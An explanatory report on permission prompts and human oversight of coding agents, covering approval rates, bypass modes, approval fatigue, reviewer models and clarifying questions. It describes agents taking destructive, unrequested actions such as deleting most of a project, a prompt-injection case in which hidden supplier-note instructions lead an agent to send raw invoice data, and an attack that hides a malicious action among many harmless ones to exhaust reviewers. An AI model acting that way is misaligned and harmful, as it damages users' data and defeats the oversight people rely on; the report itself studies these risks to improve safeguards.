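Respondents also said they read some requests more closely than others: 76.6% did so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. If they behave this way in practice, they approve a large majority of prompts quickly and read closely only the few that look risky. Prompts could then have a high approval rate and still be useful, but users would miss harmful actions that look routine.

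People may overstate how careful they are with permissions. When Salerno and colleagues asked about this in separate questions, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

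*From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. For at least one kind, 64% said often or very often. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

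Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who delegate more may come across more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that warning users will make them read prompts.

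Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were an exception. They less often approved four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. These developers may simply be more careful, or a concrete change may be easier to review than a command.

Together, the surveys support the claim that many users approve some prompts without reading them properly, but not that users read nothing. Repeated approvals also don't show that users want the agent to act alone next time. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or had a deadline, so a system that learns preferences from past approvals could wrongly count those clicks as evidence of trust.

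### How users switch prompts off

Many Claude Code users have gone beyond quick approval and stopped some or all of the prompts from appearing. Anthropic published three measures of this, each with a different base:

| Measure | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Have ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
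| Start in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The 62% includes both developers who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and developers who never see a prompt. The 25% is a better guide to how much work runs unchecked, although frequent users contribute more sessions and may account for much of that figure.

Many of the allow rules are very broad. A rule that permits any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run Python programs that can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers almost as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited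 access to the shell; otherwise, about half did. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Some of this is reasonable, since a developer may run the agent on a disposable virtual machine, where prompts protect little. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relaxed their supervision inside a sandbox, and others combined blanket approval with a list of forbidden tools, commands or credentials. Anthropic's figures don't show how many bypassed sessions had such protection. Anthropic said in its March post that many users had set up broad rules for convenience. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that clicking something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

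People outside software behaved differently when Yan let them choose in advance. Another group of 35 participants each set four rules, one each for spending, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. They had not yet faced repeated prompts, and the simulation did not hold up their own work, so they had less reason than a working developer to switch prompts off.

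Yet when this group was prompted about overreach, they allowed 67% of it, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. The rule-setting group also saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average instead of 18. This is the opposite of what would be expected if people judged each prompt more carefully when they had fewer to answer. The reason can't be determined from this experiment, because the groups differed in several ways and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-setting group.

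Because rules and bypass mode are widely used, the 97% approval rate covers only the actions that still trigger a prompt. The users most willing to let the agent act have often removed their prompts, so the 97% leaves out their approvals. Narrow allow rules remove many routine requests, which should leave a riskier set for users to judge. Broad interpreter rules do the opposite by exempting some of the most dangerous commands. Without knowing the balance of these effects, nobody can infer from the 97% how users would respond if every action required a prompt.

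Switching prompts off also limits the protection they can provide. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, even users who review every prompt perfectly would catch only 75% of those actions. A system that prompts less often could catch more harmful actions overall, despite missing some, if more users left it on.

### Do experienced users watch instead?

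Users who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent by watching and interrupting. Anthropic looked for this in its February 2026 study of Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

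Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt. With experience, users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic thinks these experienced users are monitoring actively and have a better sense of when to intervene. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

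Anthropic acknowledges two other possible explanations for these figures. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so auto-approval may have risen partly because users found the setting they had wanted all along. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction however closely anyone watches.

Longer turns could have the same effect, because the study counts interruptions per turn. If an experienced user's turns last 1.8 times as long as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of them is the same rate per minute as a beginner interrupting 5%. The experienced group may also have been unusual from the start. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. The study also reports auto-approval and interruptions as separate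 averages, so it doesn't show that the same people do both.

Even a real increase in interruptions does not necessarily improve safety. In Anthropic's sample, the common reasons for interrupting mostly concerned steering the work or saving time. Users had already received enough help in 7% of interruptions, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and had changed their requirements in 5%. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching the agent seems to be a good way to catch work heading in the wrong direction, because the problem takes time to develop and leaves visible signs, but a destructive command can finish before the user has time to stop it.

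The same survey found no sign that developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate with more safeguards. In 48 of 77 pairings of a type of development work with a type of action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more often without close review. None of 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, showed a significant link. These are self-reports, and a developer could watch an agent closely without using any formal safeguard.

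Practitioners also differ in how closely they watch agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some evidently do both, depending on the task.

People take little part in the longest turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code activity by a company that sells analytics for software teams, classed a turn as having low supervision if a person was active for no more than 30% of it. By that measure, 83% of turns in the longest 0.1% had low supervision, compared with only 9% of turns outside the longest tenth. Turn length alone explains part of the gap, since one minute of typing fills half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute one. The records also don't distinguish an interruption from an added instruction, and a person silently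 reading the screen would probably count as inactive. The result therefore doesn't rule out active monitoring, but it makes it harder to assume that somebody is watching the runs that give the agent the most time to go wrong.

Both readings probably describe some users. A developer who stays at the screen during short turns could plausibly be monitoring the agent. But when a developer starts an hour-long run and leaves, full auto-approval removes the prompts and no human check replaces them.

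### What happens when prompts are missing or unclear

Public reports show what can go wrong in both situations. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* ("YOLO mode" is a common nickname for bypass mode), Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 agent systems and came mostly from public issue trackers. Of the 290, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused any known damage.

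Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, a prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. At least six reports involved both. User review was rarely the only problem, as Zhong and colleagues also found faults in the model's behaviour in 168 reports and in the harness in 218.

Even a careful reader can't always tell from a prompt what they are approving. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine because developers run such files to install software, but the command doesn't show what the code in the file will do. In another example, Codex was asked to replace one word in a file and proposed a long chain of shell commands. The prompt showed the commands and offered to stop asking about the editing tool they used. Accepting that offer would have permitted far more than the one replacement.

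The 80 reports involving auto-approval show that removing prompts can have serious consequences, but not how much it raises the risk. They make up 28% of the collection, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but this similarity doesn't show that bypassing adds little danger. The reports cover many products over two years, unattended sessions may contain more actions, and people are more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a minor one. The collection also omits almost every case where a prompt worked, because users have nothing to report when they refuse a command and nothing happens.

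The losses can be large enough to justify a prompt that catches only a few harmful actions. Of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

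Zhong and colleagues argue that the remedy is to show people the effects of commands and let them decide later. They built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The user reviews the changes together at the end, and the agent can inspect and undo its own mistakes along the way. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

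This works for changes to files because the user can discard them before they become permanent. It can't undo the leak of a password, so YoloFS still stops the agent and asks the user before letting it read a sensitive file. It also can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

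## Whether users asked often still catch harmful actions

An approval rate alone isn't enough to calculate how often users catch harmful actions, so researchers usually plant a harmful request among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse it.

Approval fatigue means that a person becomes less likely to refuse a harmful action as they answer more prompts, while everything else stays the same, including the kind of action, the information in the prompt, the time available and the agent's record of mistakes. These conditions are held constant because people also approve without much thought for other reasons.

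| Cause | Why the person approves | What happens to the catch rate | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Earlier prompts have worn down their attention | Falls as prompts accumulate | Fewer prompts |
| Justified trust | The agent has rarely been wrong about this kind of action | Falls for that kind of action only | Nothing, if the remaining risk is small |
| Not understanding the prompt | They can't tell what the action will do | Low from the first prompt | Clearer information |
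| Time pressure | They need the agent to carry on | Falls near a deadline and recovers afterwards | Deciding at a quieter moment |

Approving an agent's requests with little checking can be a sound decision when harm is unlikely enough, but it can also be a sign of fatigue. To tell the two apart, a researcher could plant a risky command of an unfamiliar kind. A user with justified trust would slow down, while a fatigued user would approve it like the others. Self-reports are less useful here, because users who say they have become less careful may be tired or may have learned that the agent seldom makes mistakes.

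### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest direct measurement is a coding study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

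Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's reviewer model, which judges actions in place of the user in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the model disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, or neither stopped.

| | Model blocked the command | Model allowed the command |
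|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the model had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the model alone. The testers were a poor backup because they refused only 5% of the commands the model allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed level. Some users reach 50 prompts easily. Zhong and colleagues describe people who turn prompts off because they would otherwise face hundreds per session.

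This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Some testers may not have understood the command or may have had no reason to care, and others may already have been in the habit of approving from earlier work with agents. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

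The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If testers who approved quickly also got through more prompts, the group that saw the command late would have included a larger share of careless people, and the catch rate would have fallen even if nobody became less attentive.

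### How far the result carries over to real work

The artificial setting is a bigger concern than chance, which with this many testers would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, while a developer on a real project knows which database holds customers' records and would suffer if the agent deleted it.

Research on browser warnings gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) compared laboratory studies with records of real browsing. In two laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of people continued past a Firefox warning that the browser could not verify a website's identity. In real browsing, users continued past a similar warning 33% of the time. People therefore heeded the warnings about 1.5 to 3.4 times as often in real use. In one of the laboratory studies, more than 40%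 of participants said the setting influenced them to continue, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

If real stakes improved the testers' performance by the same ratio, their catch rate would be between 20% and 46%. The comparison is rough, because the wording of the warnings had changed and a shell command is harder to read than a browser warning. But even 46% is only about half the model's 89%. The lack of personal stakes could greatly affect the size of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain why the model caught more than the testers.

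Other features of the test could have made the testers perform better than developers do in practice. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and every session included a dangerous command, whereas a developer may go weeks without seeing one. In Yan's study of everyday tasks, where overreach was frequent, the group that had to decide on every action refused 60% of the overreaching actions. Showing only one harmful prompt per session therefore makes Anthropic's test more realistic, although it weakens the evidence for a decline.

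Different commands could reverse the result. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, and it had designed the reviewer model to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Some actions are harmful only because of something the user knows but hasn't told the agent, for example that an old-looking folder holds the only copy of a colleague's data. A person could well catch more of these than the model, and the test doesn't show how common they are.

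A catch rate also leaves out needless refusals. A reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100% of the harmful ones and be useless. Anthropic's report of the experiment gives no rate of needless refusals for the testers or the model. It therefore supports the claim that the model caught more of these harmful commands, but isn't enough on its own to show that the model made better decisions overall.

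Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. That interest probably didn't affect the count of refusals, but it could have influenced the choice of commands, testers and measures. The testers' occupation is also unclear, because the article describes them as professional testers and its chart caption describes them as developers. Simon Willison, a software developer writing about the announcement on his blog, agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He also noted that the model missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

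Anthropic has some similar evidence from real work. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, that alone could also produce a gap.

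### How more prompts can catch less

If each prompt uses up some attention, prompts about harmless actions can leave a person less able to catch a harmful one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation to explore this. A program called a guard gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions below a threshold run and sends the rest to a person. After ℓ earlier reviews, the person's catch rate is:

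r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do while still catching every harmful action. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. A person with a capacity of 25 catches 60% of harmful actions after 45 reviews and 20% from the 65th review onwards.

Harmful actions can get through because the guard never asks the user about them or because a tired user approves them. With a lower threshold for asking, the guard misses fewer harmful actions but the user misses more. Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding actions and found the best balance between these two kinds of error for three capacities.

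| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through when the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best shares are high because Turan chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were risky enough to need approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the best share would be much smaller. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, and ten harmful ones are spread evenly among them. A guard could ask about all 200, or only about the 40 that look riskiest, which include eight of the harmful ones. The table compares the two policies under Turan's curve and under catch rates of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, which are close to those in Anthropic's test.

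| Assumed catch rates | Harmful actions caught when asked about all 200 | Harmful actions caught when asked about 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve, capacity of 25 | 3.8 of 10 | 7.6 of 10 |
| Close to Anthropic's test | 0.8 of 10 | 1.4 of 10 |

Asking about fewer actions catches more harmful ones in both rows, but at the lower catch rates the person still misses most of them. The advantage also depends on how well the guard selects harmful actions. If it picked 40 actions at random, they would include about two harmful ones, and a person whose catch rate follows Turan's curve would catch 1.9, half as many as they would by reviewing everything. In this example, the guard has to include about four of the ten harmful actions in the 40 to match a review of everything. Cutting prompts without regard to risk would reduce safety even for someone who tires quickly.

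The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the curve, and the rise and fall in safety follows from that assumption. A fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The model also leaves out recovery during breaks.

Turan labelled the actions alone, and others might disagree about which were harmful. Three language models also labelled the 125 actions, in the roles of cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers. The cautious one labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A catch rate is therefore most meaningful for clear cases, like the commands Anthropic planted.

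An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions, after which its chance of success began to rise. By about 250 harmless actions, the chance had reached its maximum of around 80% under both policies.

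### When the prompt leaves out the danger

A fully attentive person can still approve a harmful action if the confirmation prompt leaves out information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

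The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the filename looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Reading the prompt more slowly wouldn't reveal this.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that shows the consequence of an action. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and describes the combined effect in plain language. In their example, the description is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that description. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to decide.

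They compared it with three other screens in an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
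| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Approvals of harmful requests were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. Reorganising the same facts around the consequence reduced approvals by a further 8.3 points, but this difference is uncertain. After adjustment for the task and other factors, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

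The consequence screen did not help when a violation depended on a link across several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave people far more reason to stay alert than they would have at work. The experiment is better evidence that missing information causes mistakes than it is of how many mistakes a better screen would prevent in daily use.

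Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence screen than with the short description, which would add up to about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. People also refused harmless requests slightly more often, which could delay useful work.

In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues used their software, which traces where a file came from, to block any action that it judged to be a violation or couldn't assess. Harmful effects fell from 52 to six in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to seven on another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When the system received only part of the record of the agent's actions, it blocked much more legitimate work, and the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 76.7%.

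### Better prompts or fewer prompts

Earlier research on security warnings supports both remedies. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app. Android's designers had put all the requests on one screen because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to click "OK" automatically. Most people ignored it anyway. In a laboratory study, four of 24 participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them.

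Many of those who did read the list would not have understood it. In a separate survey, only eight of 302 respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The label "Full Internet access", for example, names something the app can use but doesn't explain what might go wrong. Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead, and dropping warnings about permissions with no clear risk.

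Three of the ten participants who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them said they used to read them and had stopped, which suggests fatigue. About 90% of apps triggered a warning, so even one warning per app was too many to be much help in telling an unusual app from an ordinary one.

Browser warnings show that people can respond well to an interruption. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings. Users continued past only 7% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and 9% to 18% of those about phishing, in which a fake website tries to steal personal information. Nearly all of these warnings were correct.

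Warnings about a website's identity were less reliable, because a legitimate but badly configured website could trigger them. Chrome users continued past 70% of these warnings. They continued most often and fastest past the most common type of error, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of warning fatigue. This evidence is indirect, since people may also have continued because they had good reason to think the error was usually harmless.

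Making a warning harder to dismiss did little. Chrome required two clicks to get past its malicious-software warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to get past, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. Optional explanations also did little, as people opened Chrome's help text on only 1.6% of identity warnings. Adding a second "Are you sure?" to an agent's confirmations or putting a command's effects behind a link would probably help little.

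Detailed prompts take longer to read, so people have time to read them only if there are few. At the median times from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 200 short prompts would take 54 minutes of a person's day, while 40 prompts that explain the consequence would take 22 minutes.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts, but they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Reducing prompts is most likely to help when it removes requests that are nearly always harmless and leaves people with enough information to judge the rest. When the user has to know what a command does inside a script or where a file's contents came from, improving the prompt matters more than reducing the number of prompts, because even someone who sees only one a day could miss the danger.

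## When a clarifying question saves work

A permission prompt helps only if the user can recognise a bad action, whereas a clarifying question helps when the user knows something the agent needs. The agent told to "clean up old branches" could have asked at least three questions, and only one of them was about what the user wanted.

| Question | What it asks for | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
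| Do you mean only the branches on your machine, or also those on the server? | The user's intention | Only the user |
| May I delete these branches from the server? | Permission | The user, or a rule the user has set |
| Which of these branches has the team already merged? | A fact | The agent, by running a command |

An agent can have permission to act and still misunderstand what the user wants. A developer may agree to deletions on the server while thinking of a different set of branches. A refusal without a reason is just as uninformative, because the agent can't tell whether the user objects to one command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between these two kinds of refusal, and also between what an agent may do and what the user intended. According to Anthropic's documentation, users of programs built on Claude Code's software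 can attach a reason to a refusal, suggest an alternative or send a new instruction.

Asking the user for a fact is wasteful when the agent could find it itself. But the user may be the only source for some facts, such as what appeared on their screen when a program crashed.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent has found two readings of a request, and the likelier one has an 80% chance of being right. If a wrong guess leads to 40 minutes of rework, guessing adds an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes. A question that takes three minutes therefore saves five minutes on average.

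More generally, let q be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, R the rework in minutes, a the chance that the user's answer prevents the mistake, and c the cost of the stop. The question pays when:

q × a × R > c

The rule for clarifying questions has the same form as the rule for permission prompts, but the typical probabilities differ. Perhaps one action in a hundred is harmful, whereas a vague request can easily leave the agent with a one-in-five chance of guessing wrong. A clarifying question can therefore save more time than it takes, even when a mistake would waste less than an hour.

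The table assumes that the user's answer always prevents the mistake. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Rework | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | Ask |
| Rework is cheap | 20% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | Guess |
| The agent is nearly sure | 5% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | Guess |
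| The user answers after half an hour, and somebody needs the result | 20% | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 33 minutes | Guess |
| The same delay, but a wrong guess wastes five hours | 20% | 300 minutes | 60 minutes | 33 minutes | Ask |

Rework can take little of the user's time because the agent does most of it. If the agent works for 30 of the 40 minutes and the user for ten, a user who is in no hurry loses only the ten. Faster agents also lower R, but they don't shorten the time the user needs to notice the mistake and explain it. If nobody notices the mistake, the loss can be much larger than the rework.

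When the user has gone home for the night, a question that halts all the work may delay it by eight hours. If all eight hours count as lost time, stopping is worthwhile only when a wrong guess would waste more than about 40 hours. For ordinary mistakes, the agent should work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, or follow the likelier reading and record the assumption for the user to check in the morning. It could also produce both versions, if the extra agent time matters little. It is usually best to ask before the user leaves, when the same question takes three minutes.

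Asking several questions at once also helps. Suppose each stop takes two minutes in lost concentration plus one minute per question, and the agent has five questions that would each save an average of 1.5 minutes. Each question would take three minutes if asked separately, so none would be worthwhile. Asking all five together would take seven minutes and save 7.5.

All of this depends on the agent estimating q reasonably well. An agent that has noticed only one reading of the request will set q to zero and never ask.

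### An experiment with missing details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much questions help when a request lacks important details. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from 12 Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. A language model shortened each report, leaving out the details needed to solve it. On average, the short versions kept less than a tenth of the specific names and terms in the originals.

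Each agent worked from the full report, from the short version with no chance to ask questions, and from the short version with a simulated user who had the full report. The simulated user was a second language model that answered only from the full report and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. In the third setting, the agent's prompt stated that the user was holding back useful details and required the agent to ask for them in no more than three exchanges.

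All six models solved significantly more problems when they could ask questions. The largest relative improvement was 74%, which would take an agent from 20 solved problems in 100 to about 35. But asking questions did not make up for everything the short version had left out.

| Model | Success with questions, as a share of success with the full report | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 4.0 |
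| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Up to 80% | 3.5 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 2.6 |

Asking questions raised the success rate but didn't shorten the agent's work. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps per task when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, and a sixth model, Qwen 3 Coder, took about 65 either way. Any work saved for the user would have come from having fewer wrong solutions to find and correct, and the experiment didn't measure that saving.

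The study's design probably made questions look more valuable than they are in everyday use. The simulated user replied immediately and was never annoyed. The short versions were also vaguer than most vague reports by real people, which more often include error messages and code fragments. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models already knew parts of the solutions from training data. A model that remembers a fix can succeed without asking, which would make questions look less valuable.

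### Whether agents know when to ask

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of full and short reports and let them decide whether to ask questions. The researchers tried three instructions: a neutral one to ask about anything unclear and otherwise proceed, a moderate one to check carefully for missing details first, and a strong one stating that success depended on having all the details.

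The table gives some of the results and illustrates what they would mean for a user, assuming that asking takes three minutes, each useful question saves the eight minutes from the earlier example, and a needless question saves nothing.

| Model and instruction | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Minutes saved per 100 tasks if 50 lack details | Minutes saved per 100 tasks if 10 lack details |
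|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56% | 8% | 128 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% | 201 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 19% | 0% | 48 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 91% | 24% | 192 | −19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 94% | 93% | 96 | −204 |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Llama asks about nearly every task. This still saves time if half of all tasks lack details, but if only one in ten does, the user loses more than three hours per 100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate instruction asks about nearly all the incomplete tasks, but when only one task in ten is incomplete, more than two-thirds of its questions are needless. An agent that does well on a benchmark full of vague tasks could therefore irritate a developer who writes careful requests.

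The wording of the instruction changed behaviour a great deal, and not always in the intended direction. With the strong instruction, Deepseek-v2 asked questions on 6% of the incomplete tasks, down from 69% with the neutral one. Claude Sonnet 4 improved, asking more often when details were missing and less often when they weren't. A vendor can't assume that an instruction to ask questions will work the same way on its next model.

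These are old models by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current products perform. The experiment also counted only questions asked in the first three exchanges, so an agent that began work and asked later, after finding a contradiction in the code, would have counted as failing to ask.

### Which questions help

The number of questions a model asked was a poor guide to how much it learned. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated learning by comparing numerical representations of what each model knew before and after the exchange. Qwen 3 Coder scored highest, at 0.179, but asked six questions per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with four.

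The Claude Sonnet models typically explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as which behaviour was wrong or what input caused a failure. Qwen and Deepseek asked immediately, partly about details already in the code. Some of Deepseek's questions were so specific that a typical user couldn't have answered them. Llama asked questions that were too broad to produce much information, such as whether there were any known workarounds.

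The results for file locations suggest an exception to the advice never to ask for facts the agent could look up. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, and the models asked for their locations in 9% to 31% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks in which it obtained the locations and 38% of the others. An agent that searches badly may save work by asking a user who knows the answer. But the models chose when to ask, so the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

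The benefit was smaller for the two strongest models. With file locations, Claude Sonnet 4 did about six percentage points better and Qwen did about three points worse, although the paper reports inconsistent success rates for both models. Qwen often searched for the files even after receiving their locations, so the user's answer was wasted.

Although Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost exactly the same amount from the user, Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%, because good answers can't make up for weak programming.

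### Larger projects and newer models

Newer models still have trouble with incomplete requests when the projects are larger. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. Each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request for a new program and could question a simulated client without limit. Another model checked every reply for accuracy before the agent received it. The agent then had to build the program without further help.

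Li and colleagues measured how well the agent understood the client separately from how well it programmed. After the agent's conversation with the client, they made two copies of its session. In one, the agent built the program, which had to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answered about five questions on what the client wanted, and a third model marked its responses against reference answers. Because the copies were separate, the questions couldn't give the agent hints while it built the program.

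| Model | Programs that passed every test | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

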